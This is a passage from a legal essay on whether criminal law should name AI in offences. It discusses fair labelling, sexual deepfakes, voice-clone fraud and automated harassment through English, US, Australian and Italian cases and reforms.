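Federal law already divides fraud by means and by victim, with separate statutes for the mails, the wires, banks and health care. Baer complains that the public learns almost nothing from these divisions about which frauds are worse. An offence of fraud by AI would add one more means to the list. Someone reading the conviction would learn that the criminal used AI, but not whether he had stolen $500 or ruined a thousand pensioners.

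She would distinguish planned frauds from impulsive ones, deliberate lies from reckless ones, and completed schemes from hopeless attempts. Rewriting the whole code along these lines seems politically impossible to her, so she proposes a minor fraud offence with a maximum sentence of a year, along with low-level felonies. She also considers an aggravated offence for schemes that are carefully planned or aimed at vulnerable people. A criminal who cloned a woman's voice to defraud her father might well qualify, but so might one who imitated her voice without AI.

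The label "fraud" therefore conveys the kind of wrong well but its degree badly. The father can see from the conviction that someone deceived him to get his money, whereas the colleague in the invented case could not see from a harassment conviction that anyone had done something sexual to her.

### Sexual deepfakes under older labels

English courts were convicting people over fake sexual images before Parliament created an offence of sharing them. Davide Buccheri, who worked at the investment firm M&G, made a gallery of fake pornographic pictures of a colleague after she refused to give him her number. He posted it online and then told her bosses about it to discredit her. A court convicted him of harassment and jailed him for 16 weeks, according to BBC News' *City worker jailed for fake porn posts of colleague*.

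In 2021 Alex Woolf, a former BBC Young Composer of the Year, admitted using clothed photographs of 15 women he knew and asking Reddit users to paste their faces onto the bodies of porn actresses. He posted the results on porn sites. BBC News' *Composer Alex Woolf posted stolen pictures on porn sites* reports that he pleaded guilty to 15 counts of a communications offence, which covers messages that are grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing. He received a 20-week suspended sentence.

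The two men made and posted much the same kind of picture, yet their records show different offences, neither of them sexual. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) described the law of the time as a "patchwork" that had developed piecemeal. If fair blame means treating like cases alike, this was a failure, though a larger one for Woolf's victims than for Buccheri's. "Harassment" at least records that Buccheri targeted someone, and it covers his attempt to damage her at work, which an image offence alone would not. Woolf's offence concerns the message, so a reader of his record would not learn that the images showed real women, let alone that he knew them.

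Officials and journalists supplied the missing label. The prosecutor in Woolf's case spoke of "the sexual exploitation of victims", and the court sent him on a sex offender programme. Varsity, Cambridge's student newspaper, called the crimes sexual offences in *University condemns sexual offences committed by Alexander Woolf*, which was legally wrong but gave readers a better idea of what he had done. So the official label may matter little while reporters are interested, but it matters more years later, when someone has only the record to go on, and in the many cases that no newspaper covers.

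Unofficial labels can also mislead. Lafferty's (2018) article explained that Buccheri's pictures were composites, but its headline, *Former M&G employee jailed for revenge porn*, did not. According to Hobbs, in *Virtual Violence and Harms Beyond the Screen*, most people take "revenge porn" to mean sharing real intimate images without consent. Someone who read only the headline would probably have concluded that real intimate pictures of the woman existed, which is the same false impression that a deepfake creates.

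Courts can sometimes impose heavy sentences under older, general offences. The AI Incident Database records that an Australian court jailed Andrew Hayler, a Sydney bartender, for nine years on 28 counts after he uploaded altered images of dozens of women he knew to a pornography website. The case for a new label therefore has to rest on the kind of wrong rather than its seriousness.

The Law Commission has already accepted this reasoning for cyberflashing, which means sending someone an unsolicited picture of one's genitals. Prosecutors could already charge it as a communications offence. SCL's *Law Commission proposes changes to communication offences*, from a society for technology lawyers, gives "fair labelling" as one reason for making it a sexual offence too, because the conduct is sexual and victims compare its impact to that of other sexual offences. The change also has practical effects,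 such as letting courts make Sexual Harm Prevention Orders, which restrict what an offender may do. *The Moral Foundations of Fair Labelling*, a 2024 Cambridge doctoral thesis, argues that a conviction gives someone a legal status as well as a description, so a wrong label can leave them with the wrong rights and duties.

The Law Commission's *Reforms to protect victims of online abuse and safeguard freedom of expression* recommended defining the new offence as sending images or video recordings of genitals. The definition applies however they are sent, whether by Apple's AirDrop or otherwise. Parliament treated sexual deepfakes similarly when it put the sharing offence in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The Solicitors Journal notes that this offence covers real images as well as fake ones. Buccheri and Woolf would today face a charge for a sexual offence whose text does not mention AI.

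### What to call the wrong

People who agree that sexual deepfakes need their own label still disagree about the words. McGlynn and Toparlak object to every part of "deepfake porn". They object to "deepfake" because the man who coined it was making pornographic videos of women without their consent. "Fake" suggests the harm is unreal too, and "porn" suggests lawful material that the people in it agreed to make. They say victims struggle to name and understand what happened to them when the available words convey consent and sexual gratification.

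They prefer "sexual digital forgery", a term from American draft legislation, because it stresses that someone has stolen a woman's likeness and made a false representation of her, and because it sounds like a crime. Yet they mostly write "sexually explicit deepfakes" because it is easier to understand. This is sensible, since people can't learn from a label they don't recognise. The New South Wales parliamentary researcher Tom Gotsis also uses the latter phrase in *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW* (2025).

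The problem with "forgery" is that it puts deception at the centre of the wrong, since a forger usually wants people to take his work for the real thing. A man who sends round a picture clearly marked as fake has still made a sexual image of his colleague without her consent. SpaceXSI is already arguing in the Asato case that reasonable viewers would know the Grok images were fictitious, and a label built on falsehood would make that kind of argument easier.

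McGlynn and Toparlak's account of the harm also fits the word poorly. They argue that sexual deepfakes are in effect real images and that making them is a new form of voyeurism. If they are right, the harm to the woman is more like that of secret filming than that of forging banknotes, and the best label would cover both secret filming and deepfakes. "Image-based sexual abuse" would do this, and Gotsis reports that people have classed sexual deepfakes that way. He reports that they have also been classed as "AI-facilitated abuse", which would group them with other misuses of AI and separate them from secretly filmed or leaked pictures.

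The English creation offence uses the term "purported intimate image". The phrase is accurate and avoids both "porn" and "fake", but few people would use it to tell a friend what had happened to them. Newspapers will probably keep writing "deepfake" regardless.

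## Whether using AI changes the wrong done

Criminal law names the means used to commit some wrongs but not others. A fraud conviction records that the offender lied, for example, but a wounding conviction does not record that the offender used a knife. A legislature that wants to name AI in an offence has to show that using AI is part of the wrong, as lying is part of fraud, and not only a means of committing it.

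### When the means belong in the definition

In *Rationality and the Rule of Law in Offences Against the Person* (1994), the legal philosopher John Gardner defended Victorian assault law against the Law Commission, which wanted to replace it with offences graded by how bad the injury was and whether the offender had intended or foreseen it. Gardner thought this confused the harm with the wrong. Whether someone takes your money by deception or by force, you are equally poor afterwards, but being conned and being mugged are different wrongs.

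Gardner thought the same was true of violence. Section 20 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861 punishes "inflicting" grievous bodily harm, which courts then took to require violent force, so poisoning did not count. Section 18, the more serious offence, applies to people who intend grievous harm and covers harm caused "by any means whatsoever". He explained the difference by arguing that people who intend a result can choose how to bring it about, so if the law prohibited one method they would switch to another, whereas people who don't intend the result can't plan their way round the rule. Legislators therefore have good reason to leave out some or all of the reference to means when they prohibit an intended result.

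This counts against naming AI in the offence, because almost everyone who makes a sexual deepfake intends to make it. Under an offence like South Australia's, which covers AI-generated pictures, someone who knows the law can avoid it by using an ordinary image editor.

But Gardner thought the law should sometimes distinguish offences by the means used. He admired the 1861 Act's separate provisions on poisoning, choking and explosives, because ordinary people see these as different kinds of act. On his account, what an act expresses depends on its public meaning in a particular culture, which neither the offender nor the victim can settle alone. Offences that follow these shared distinctions also guide people who will never read a statute.

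The criminal lawyer Jeremy Horder defended detailed offences in the same year, on grounds of fair labelling. According to Tolley, in *Jeremy Horder, ‘Rethinking Non-fatal Offences Against the Person’ (1994)*, he wanted offences to capture the moral essence of what the offender did, and reserved the most serious ones for people who, for example, castrate, dismember or blind their victims. Most of these categories describe the victim's loss rather than the attacker's tool. Horder's approach would therefore support an offence of sexual violation more readily than an offence of misusing AI.

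Tolley objects that his scheme depends more on social and cultural assumptions than he admits. This criticism applies less to Gardner, who says openly that the meanings come from the culture. But Gardner's view is hard for legislators to apply to new technology, because the public may not yet have settled what using it means.

In a 2015 report on the 1861 Act, the Law Commission restated its view that there should be a few broad offences, ranked by harm and culpability, that do not name particular technologies, because such references go out of date. The Act mentions laudanum, for example. It also makes it an offence to set a man trap or similar "engine", which a court in the 1960s held to cover mechanical devices but not electrical ones. Murder, by contrast, covers every method of killing, and people understand it well. The law professor Ian Dennis, responding to the Commission's consultation,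 accepted Gardner's point about property crimes but saw no gain in moral clarity from separating stabbing from punching or kicking.

The Commission conceded that the public particularly condemns poisoning and the use of explosives, but thought harm and culpability could explain this. Someone who uses explosives without meaning to cause serious injury is still being dangerously irresponsible. Prosecutors could charge that person with causing danger as well as with a general injury offence.

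Gardner and the Commission disagree about poisons and kicks, but they set similar conditions for prohibitions that name AI. Using AI would have to turn what the offender did into a different act, or make it more harmful or blameworthy.

### Replacing the AI with a human forger

One way to check whether AI changes the wrong is to imagine that the offender has no AI but can edit, mimic or write as convincingly as any model. If the victim would have the same complaint, and people would describe the act in the same words, AI is not part of the wrong. The offender must have the skill himself, because a hired forger would be a second person who sees the picture and might refuse to make it. Human forgers are slow, so the test holds the number of forgeries constant and cannot show the effect of volume, which needs separate treatment.

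The cloned voice is the easiest case. The father would have lost the same savings to the same lie if a gifted impressionist had phoned him and pretended to be his daughter. In either case, his daughter could complain that someone had used her identity to rob him. AI lets people with no talent for mimicry commit the crime, and lets them make many more calls, but it does not change what happens to the father on any one call.

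Using AI may even reduce an offender's blame for a call made in a stranger's voice, because someone who practises the voice for months shows more planning than someone who uploads a clip. Italy's aggravating factor for AI use partly avoids this problem, because it can depend on how much damage the AI caused. But a human mimic who caused as much damage would deserve the same increase in sentence.

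Sexual images of a child who does not exist are a harder case because there is no individual victim for a court to vindicate. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on such images in 2002 partly for this reason. Gardner's account of public meaning still explains how making one could be wrong. He argues that an act can express a base attitude whether or not expressing it makes anyone suffer, and a realistic picture of a child being abused treats children as objects for sexual use.

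A painting that looked exactly like a photograph would express the same thing as an AI-generated image, and English law already treats the two alike. In 1994 Parliament extended the ban on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". Drawings and cartoons come under a separate offence with a lower maximum sentence. The law therefore draws its line at realism, which also matters in practice because police who find a realistic picture may spend weeks looking for a child to rescue.

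An image generator may differ from a painter in one respect. If a developer trained it on photographs of real abuse, the children in them have a complaint about every picture it makes of an imaginary child, because someone has used their abuse again. Across the four cases, this is the best candidate for a wrong that depends on how AI works. But the developer is mainly responsible, and the man who typed the prompt may know nothing about the training data. A painter who learned his trade from such photographs would also have wronged the children in them.

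### When more of the same becomes something else

The forger test is least informative about automated harassment, which depends on volume. Suppose a man sets AI agents to write to a woman he resents, and over one weekend she receives 4,000 messages from 300 accounts, each message mentioning something true about her life. A single forger could not do this, but a roomful of paid trolls could, and her experience would be much the same.

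Volume can change the kind of wrong done, and harassment law already reflects this by requiring conduct on more than one occasion. But the basic offence makes no further distinction by volume, so a man who sends three abusive messages and a man who arranges for 4,000 to be sent can have the same conviction and face the same maximum sentence.

Yet the two cases differ, because a woman can block three accounts and carry on, but she can't block new ones as fast as software opens them. She may have to give up her phone number, her email address and the websites where she finds work. A more serious offence of harassment on a scale that drives someone out of ordinary life would describe this well. Its definition should mention the scale and not the software, so that it also covers the people who ran the troll room.

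Volume also builds up across many offenders. One website that "strips" photographs of women received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021, according to the Law Commission. By July 2024 the largest site for sexual deepfakes had 14 million visits a month, according to a briefing by McGlynn and Toparlak. Their later article, *The 'new voyeurism'* (2025), describes an "invisible threat" that now pervades the lives of all women and girls.

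Fedorczyk similarly argues in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* that the harm reaches women as a group. Many women feel that anyone could make a fake sexual image of them at any time, and some may stop posting pictures or withdraw from online life to prevent it.

Cheap software has plausibly produced a difference in kind here. When convincing forgery took rare skill, few women had reason to think about it before sharing a holiday photograph. But no individual user created this general threat. A man who makes one picture of his colleague adds very little to it, and his conviction should record what he did to her.

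The general threat gives legislators a reason to act now on a wrong they could ignore when it was rare. It also gives them a reason to look at suppliers, since a single popular app can account for a large part of the threat.

### The picture nobody else sees

In the invented case, the man sent the picture to three people. Suppose instead that he makes it, looks at it and keeps it on his phone, and his colleague never finds out.

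In 2022 the Law Commission advised against offences of making or possessing a fake intimate image, according to *Sexting* (2022), a blog post that reproduces its recommendations. But for *sharing*, the Commission thought it should not matter whether an image was original, altered or created (*Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the Commission's summary of the project).

Colette Allen, a media law podcaster, set out and criticised the Commission's reasons on the blog Inforrm. The Commission accepted that making a sexual deepfake violates the woman's sexual autonomy. But it thought the harm became serious enough for the criminal law only when someone shared the picture, and that a woman who did not know about the picture suffered little or no harm. It therefore thought that criminalising the making of such pictures would interfere disproportionately with the maker's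 freedom of expression. It saw secretly taking an intimate photograph as different, because this violates privacy more tangibly, whether or not the woman ever learns of it.

Allen called this inconsistent, because the Commission also recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in any intimate image case. If the wrong lies in the act, she argued, a lack of harm can't excuse the maker. This doesn't follow. Speeding is an offence because it tends to get people hurt, yet prosecutors need not prove that a speeding driver hurt anyone. The Commission left harm out of the definition for practical reasons, chiefly that harm is hard to define and that having to prove it would obstruct prosecutions. It could consistently believe that sharing these images usually does serious harm and that making them usually does not.

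The comparison with secret photography is more difficult for the Commission. If a hidden camera wrongs a woman who never discovers it, her ignorance can't be enough to make a deepfake harmless. The Commission must therefore rely on a difference between the two pictures. The camera shows the man what her body looks like, which she had chosen to keep from him, whereas the app shows him a guess.

McGlynn and Toparlak think the resemblance matters more. They call the making of sexual deepfakes the "new voyeurism" and see it as the root of the problem. The best argument for their comparison is that voyeurism is wrong for more than what the voyeur finds out. A man who secretly films his former wife in the shower may learn nothing new about her body, but like the man with the app, he has used someone for a sexual purpose as though their agreement did not matter.

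Gardner offers some support, holding that the rape of a woman who was drugged and never learns what happened still expresses a base attitude towards her. A deepfake is much less grave than a rape because nobody touches the woman, but her ignorance doesn't excuse it any more than it excuses the rape. If the colleague found the picture five years later, she would probably say that he had wronged her when he made it, not when she found it.

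In Durham University's *Deepfake porn* (2024), McGlynn accepts that it is legitimate to worry about legislators making too many things criminal, but says that the law around the world has punished harms to women too little, especially online abuse. She does not think criminal justice is the only remedy, or even the main one.

The Canadian criminologist Lara Karaian, in *Addressing Deepfake Porn Doesn't Require New Criminal Laws*, rejects the comparison between deepfake porn and sexual violence. She argues that people need someone's permission to have sex with them but not to fantasise about them, and cites a survey of 1,516 adults in which 52% of the women and 62% of the men had fantasised about sex with a celebrity. In her view, a fake is not sexual violence merely because it distresses someone, and existing laws already cover harassment, extortion and invasion of privacy. She also thinks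 that criminal law has largely failed to prevent violence and has caused more of it.

*Indicting Deepfakes* (2023), published by the Centre for Free Expression, likens deepfakes to the "porno collages" of earlier decades, which men made by pasting the faces of women they liked onto pornographic pictures. This suggests the strongest objection to an offence of making deepfakes. A man can imagine his colleague naked, describe her in a diary, sketch her, make a collage or run her photograph through an app, all without her agreement. If the wrong were only that he used her sexually without her agreement, the daydream would be wrong in the same way, and no liberal legislature should punish a daydream. People who want to punish the making of deepfakes therefore have to explain how it differs from these other acts.

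Karaian's evidence about motives is weaker than this argument. It comes partly from the psychologist David Ley, who reports from clinical practice that loss, shame, hope and fantasy drive men who make fake pornography more often than misogyny does. Men who see a psychologist may not be typical of those who make it. A fantasy about a film star also does little to explain why someone would make such pictures of a colleague.

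The best answer to the daydream objection is that a realistic picture exists outside the man's head, where other people could see it. Allen points out that someone may hack or leak it, and that the maker is responsible for creating this risk. A leaked diary would embarrass the colleague, but readers would know he had made it up, whereas many people who saw the leaked picture would believe she had posed for it.

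McGlynn (2024), in *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, adds that a woman who learns about one image faces the possibility of more, and may suffer a deep loss of trust. Studies of victims cannot settle how much harm an undiscovered image does. Fedorczyk cites a survey in which 51% of "revenge porn" victims had considered suicide, but notes that such research did not focus on deepfakes. The survey also concerned images that someone had distributed.

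The argument from risk should appeal even to people who care only about harm and culpability. The Law Commission's own scheme for violent crime keeps offences of causing danger with poison or explosives, which apply even if nobody gets hurt. A man who keeps a realistic sexual picture of his colleague on a phone he might lose also creates a danger for that colleague.

But an offence based on danger would treat the man who made the picture as reckless with a hazardous object, which would not fit a man who deleted it a minute later. To blame that man, the law must rely on the idea that he violated her by making it. This idea is plausible but open to reasonable dispute, so it supports a minor offence better than a serious one. England's maximum sentence of about six months fits it much better than South Korea's seven years.

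Neither side's argument depends on AI. Karaian's supporters can make theirs about a collage made with scissors and glue, and McGlynn and Toparlak can make theirs about spying through a peephole. If the man had spent forty hours retouching the photograph by hand, his colleague would have the same complaint against him.

Allen argued for an offence of making deepfakes partly on the ground that making one takes a level of involvement that deserves punishment. This was reasonable in 2022, but an app can now make one from a photograph with a single tap. By Allen's measure, someone who patiently retouches a photograph by hand is now a worse offender than someone who uses the app.

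### Which offences the cases support

The case for a distinct offence is strongest for sexual deepfakes, whether or not they are shared, because the offences of harassment and fraud don't describe what is wrong with them. Realistic images of imaginary children also justify an offence separate from the one for abusing a child, though in England the existing ban covers them. Automated harassment should be a more serious degree of an existing offence, and voice cloning needs no new offence. A legislature could write each of these rules without mentioning AI, and the rules would then cover more of the people who deserve punishment.

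The considerations specific to AI, such as the use of abuse photographs in training, concern the people who build and supply the systems. They may justify rules for developers, but they give no reason to describe a user's crime differently.

Under Gardner's theory, AI could still enter the definition later, because public meanings change and legal phrases can help to change them. He thought "grievous bodily harm" worth keeping because it had become part of how people think about violence, so much so that a successful television drama was called *GBH*. If people came to regard doing something with AI as a distinct kind of act, as they do poisoning, legislators would have a reason to name it.

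The words now catching on do not suggest that this is happening. "Nudify" describes what someone did to a woman's picture, and she could use the same word if they had done it by hand.

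## Whether general offences can carry the same message

The expressive case for AI-specific prohibitions depends on its fourth premise, that general law cannot mark what is distinctive about a wrong done with AI. In the invented case, a court might want to record that the man used AI and that he made a sexual image of his colleague without her consent. General law can record the use of AI fairly easily, though a skilled forger would have wronged her just as much without it. Recording the sexual wrong is harder, because a harassment conviction doesn't depend on it.

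### Mentioning AI without a new offence

The simplest method is to name the app in the particulars of the charge. But a defendant need not accept particulars that go beyond what the offence requires. In England he can plead guilty on a written basis that disputes part of the prosecution's account, and the judge will usually hear evidence about the dispute only if it would affect the sentence. The man could therefore admit harassing his colleague while denying that he made the picture.

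A judge can say publicly what the charge leaves out. In October 2026 Judge Anne Barnett sentenced William Yeates, a 20-year-old from Adelaide, who had turned a teenager's social media photographs into pornographic images and videos. According to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026), she said that AI tools had increased the capacity to offend and to cause substantial harm. She also said that such offending falls disproportionately on women and girls, who are entitled to take part in public life online without sexualised abuse. Her message was very clear, and she could have given it without the new offence.

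But Yeates was the first person prosecuted under Australia's 2024 deepfake law, which helps explain why reporters were listening, and few will attend the fiftieth case. A judge can also choose not to mention AI, and an employer who checks the offender's record ten years later will not see what the judge said.

American prosecutors reach a wider audience through press releases. The US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026) includes "Sexually Explicit AI Photos of Children" in its full headline. The department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* announces that Austin Pittman used AI to morph images of real children, though the court sentenced him for "two child pornography crimes". Anyone who read only the headlines would learn that AI was involved, and would probably remember that better than the name of the offence.

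Prosecution guidance is aimed at officials. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most serious crime in England and Wales, flags cases involving domestic abuse, whatever the charge, so that it can monitor them and publish figures. It could do the same for sexual deepfakes. Guidance could also have led prosecutors to charge Davide Buccheri and Alex Woolf with the same offence over their fake pornography, but it could not have made that offence a sexual one.

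### Aggravated offences and longer sentences

English law's treatment of racial hostility is a useful comparison. Under the Crime and Disorder Act 1998, prosecutors can charge a racially aggravated version of certain offences, including assault, criminal damage and harassment. They must prove that the offender showed racial hostility towards the victim or was motivated by it. The aggravated version marks that hostility with its own name and a higher maximum sentence, which for common assault is two years instead of six months.

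For other offences, hostility only increases the sentence. The judge must treat it as making the crime more serious and say so in open court, but the offence keeps its ordinary name and maximum sentence. A man who shouts racial abuse while punching a stranger can therefore have "racially aggravated" on his record, but not if he does the same during a robbery.

The two methods also differ in who decides whether there was racial hostility. In a jury trial, the jurors must be sure of the hostility before they convict someone of the aggravated offence, whereas the judge alone decides on a plain increase in sentence. If the jurors acquit the defendant of the aggravated offence and convict him of the basic one, the judge cannot increase the sentence because of the hostility.

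A legislature can get some of the benefit of a label without creating a separate offence. When the Law Commission reviewed hate crime law in 2014, it recommended that the police national computer should always show when a judge had increased a sentence for hostility. Parliament could require the same record when a judge increases a sentence for the use of AI.

It isn't clear why Parliament would want to. Racial hostility belongs on the record because it is part of how the attacker treated his victim, and other people of her race learn something from it about why he chose her. The man's use of the app is not comparable evidence of his attitude to his colleague. Sexually aggravated harassment would be the closer equivalent to a racially aggravated offence. That label would include the sexual element that "harassment" omits, and it would also fit a man who made his pictures with scissors and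 glue.

An offence of AI-aggravated harassment would also require prosecutors to prove that the man used AI rather than an ordinary image editor. If they failed, he would get a lesser conviction for the same wrong.

Italy's 2025 aggravating factor applies where an AI system was an "insidious means" of committing the crime, hindered defence, or made the consequences worse. A judge can then raise the sentence by up to a third, or cancel the increase by giving more weight to mitigating circumstances.

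The phrase "insidious means" also appears in the Italian law of homicide, alongside poison. That association conveys strong condemnation, but the phrase is awkward to apply to fraud. A criminal who clones a woman's voice to trick her father has certainly been insidious. However, fraud already involves deceit, so the judge would have to decide whether the cloned voice added anything.

Italian prosecutors must set out aggravating circumstances in the charge, so a finding about AI is more formal than a judge's passing remark. But an aggravating circumstance applies only when there is an underlying crime. If a man makes a sexual deepfake, keeps it to himself and commits no offence by doing so, there is no sentence to increase by a third.

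Courts cannot apply the factor to crimes committed before it came into force on 10 October 2025. They are therefore bound to have applied it in few cases so far, and for now it remains mostly an announcement.

### Widening a definition

Where an existing offence already describes the wrong accurately, legislators can extend it. The best example is the English offence of making indecent photographs of children, which also covers realistic fakes, or "pseudo-photographs", with the same ten-year maximum. A man who generates such a picture with AI is convicted of making an indecent image of a child, and few people would think that label too mild because it doesn't mention his software.

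Canada's offence of publishing an intimate image without consent needed more change. When Parliament created the offence in 2014, it defined an intimate image as a recording of a person who had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was made. A fake doesn't meet this definition because the person it depicts was never in front of a camera. Legislators therefore had to change the definition, but they could keep the offence's name, which already described the wrong as sexual exposure without consent.

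England could have done the same. In 2015 Parliament made it an offence to disclose private sexual photographs or films in order to cause distress, but it expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. Without that exclusion, Buccheri, who used his fake gallery to discredit a colleague, would have been an obvious defendant. Some of the bad labelling of those years therefore came from a drafting decision rather than a limit on what general law can express.

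American legislators have tried both approaches. New York's existing law expressly covers digitally created or altered images, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, has separate offences for authentic images and for "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images created or altered with AI or other technology.

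Publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent carries up to two years in prison, whether the image is real or forged. Threatening to publish one carries up to two years if it is real but only 18 months if it is forged. Congress therefore treated threats to publish forged images as less serious, which is an odd message for a law against deepfakes.

The separate term also made the Act's removal requirement less certain. Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but the requirement refers only to "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service says a court might read this to exclude digital forgeries, though it also gives good reasons for the opposite reading.

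Widening a general offence to cover fake images has a drawback for victims, because a Canadian conviction does not show whether the image was real. A woman may care very much that people know it was fake. The particulars of the charge could record this, and they are better suited to adding detail to an accurate label than to correcting an inaccurate one.

### Strahler's four counts

James Strahler, from Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. According to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he sent harassing messages to at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He used AI to make a video of one of them having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He threatened to circulate images of the women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs. He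 also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos and posted them online.

Beck adds in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, an account for the news site Court Watch, that Strahler meanwhile posed as a sympathetic friend to one of his victims and told her that his heart hurt to see what was happening to her.

He pleaded guilty to four federal counts in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. According to Beck, the forgery count was for images of adults. Another count was for producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, an offence whose penalties the US Code (2010) takes from another section. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A*, a summary of that section, puts most of those penalties at five to 20 years. For stalking, Michigan Courts' *Interstate Domestic Violence Crimes* gives a maximum of five years unless there are aggravating facts such as serious injury.

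| Count | Number | Maximum for each | Does the offence depend on how he made the images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing digital forgeries of adults | 1 | 2 years | Yes |
| Cyberstalking | 2 | 5 years in ordinary cases | No |
| Producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse | 1 | 20 years | No |

Consecutive sentences at the ordinary maximum for every stalking and forgery count would have given Strahler a total of 12 years. On those figures, his 15-year sentence must have rested partly on the child count, which could have supported all of it. The forgery count could have added at most two years. The Take It Down Act applied only from 19 May 2025, so it covered no more than the last few weeks of a campaign that lasted about half a year.

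Sentences in other cases suggest the same thing. Pittman was sentenced to 14 years in the same federal district without a forgery conviction. Vincent Storme, who threatened and harassed six former partners and published a semi-nude photograph of one, received four years for cyberstalking, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Sentenced to Four Years in Federal Prison for Cyberstalking*. The cases differ in too many ways to show exactly how judges weigh each offence, but crimes against children account for much of the difference in sentence length.

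The forgery count did improve the record of what Strahler was blamed for. His stalking convictions were for pursuing the women, and only the forgery conviction was for publishing fake sexual images of an adult. The forgery count also brought the case much of its publicity. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, had a headline that attributed the full 15 years to the Act. Someone who read only that headline might conclude that publishing a deepfake of an adult carries a 15-year sentence.

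The Act probably adds more in cases against people who never contact their victims. Beck describes two men whom federal prosecutors in New York charged in May 2026. One allegedly uploaded AI-generated pornography of famous women, and the other allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, some made from high school graduation pictures. If the allegations are true, both men mistreated women without needing to message them. Cyberstalking is a poor description of that conduct, so most of the condemnation would come from the forgery offence.

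### Yeates's five counts

Yeates admitted five counts. Two were for creating sexual material that he transmitted without consent, two were for using a carriage service (the Australian legal term for a phone or internet service) in a harassing or offensive way, and one was for using a carriage service to make personal data available.

In Mamamia's *I was not yours to expose* (2026), a victim, now 19, describes first seeing her graduation photograph on a pornographic website. She told the offender in court that her face, identity and image "were never yours to take". The counts of harassment and misuse of data show that he offended someone online and disclosed information about her, but not that he made pornography of her. The new counts record that the material was sexual, that he created it and that she had not agreed.

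The specific offence therefore improved the accuracy of Yeates's record more than that of Strahler's, because Strahler's other convictions already showed serious and partly sexual crimes. But the words that improved it were "sexual" and "consent", and neither news report describes a count with AI in its name.

The specific offence did not guarantee a severe sentence either. The maximum was seven years, and the prosecutor wanted Yeates to spend some time in custody. Barnett called the offending "particularly serious" and imposed two years and three months, but she suspended the sentence on a three-year good behaviour bond of $500. The factors she took into account included his youth (he was 18 at the time of the offences), guilty plea and remorse. Andrew Hayler received nine years under older offences, but he had many more victims, so the gap does not mean that the new law is lenient.

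### What a name does for victims and police

Before England's sharing offence came into force in January 2024, police and prosecutors used the laws on harassment, stalking and malicious communications against people who made and distributed sexual deepfakes. A lawyer reviewing this record in the Solicitors Journal called their attempts "only intermittently successful". Buccheri and Woolf show that convictions were possible, but convictions are easier to find than failures, which would include women whom the police turned away and cases that prosecutors closed.

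Officials compile court statistics by offence, so a harassment conviction for a sexual deepfake looks the same as one for a quarrel between neighbours. A wrong without its own offence is therefore hard to count, and ministers can more easily ignore a problem of unknown size. This is a good practical argument for a separate offence, although prosecutors could also count the cases by flagging them.

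The best argument for a separate offence is that it helps victims and police recognise the crime before a case reaches court. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself has to suspect a crime before she reports it, and the officer she speaks to has to decide which crime it is. Under general law, one of them must notice that an offence about repeated harassment or offensive messages might apply to a picture, then check whether the harassment happened on two occasions or whether the message was offensive enough. A busy officer may well send her home. If sharing an intimate image without consent is itself an offence, she can describe what happened in almost the words of the law.

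*Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026), a legal article about blackmail with fake sexual images, describes an "institutional hesitation" in which officials treat authenticity as a sign of seriousness, so a fabricated image seems to fall below the threshold for legal action. Its main example is Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly. After a pornographic deepfake of her circulated during an election campaign, there was uncertainty about which offences applied. An ordinary victim could hardly expect the police to be more certain than they were in a politician's case.

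Graham (2025), in *Fake Images, Real Harm*, argues for distinct offences in New Zealand and gives some idea of how much might go unreported. In a 2021 survey of 6,000 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, 14% said that someone had created or shared an intimate deepfake of them. The figure probably includes some crude edits, because convincing fakes then took skill to make. Graham thinks that many victims never learn about the images and that only some of those who find out go to the police. A named offence could help women who know about the images but doubt that the police would act, but it wouldn't help those who don't know.

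Strahler's first victim went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio, a state that Cole says had no specific deepfake law, and they questioned him within two days. They charged him with minor offences, and he served no long sentence that might have stopped him. He resumed the harassment, they charged him again in April 2025, and the case reached the FBI only after more women came forward in June. The officers recognised his conduct as criminal without a specific offence for it, but treated it as far less serious than it was. A deepfake offence might have led them to take it more seriously, although the federal stalking law later used for two of his convictions was available throughout.

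Stalking has been a separate offence in England since 2012, although the basic version covers only conduct that already amounts to harassment. Parliament also gave the police a power to search premises under a warrant, so it is difficult to credit any improvement that followed to naming the offence alone. Ten years later, a group of organisations that support victims formally complained that officers were still treating stalking as a series of minor incidents.

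Investigators face other obstacles whatever the offence is called. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported experts' warnings, after Strahler's guilty plea, that such cases were becoming harder to prosecute. The Solicitors Journal points out that a suspect under England's creation offence can say somebody else sent him the picture. The police would then have to examine his devices to trace its origin, and they may never find the picture unless they are already searching those devices for another reason.

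None of these arguments about reporting and policing requires a name that mentions AI, and such a name might even do harm. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself usually can't tell how it was made. If the offence were called "AI-generated sexual abuse", she and the officer would have to guess the method before they knew whether the offence applied.

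## United States courts on laws that single out AI-made speech

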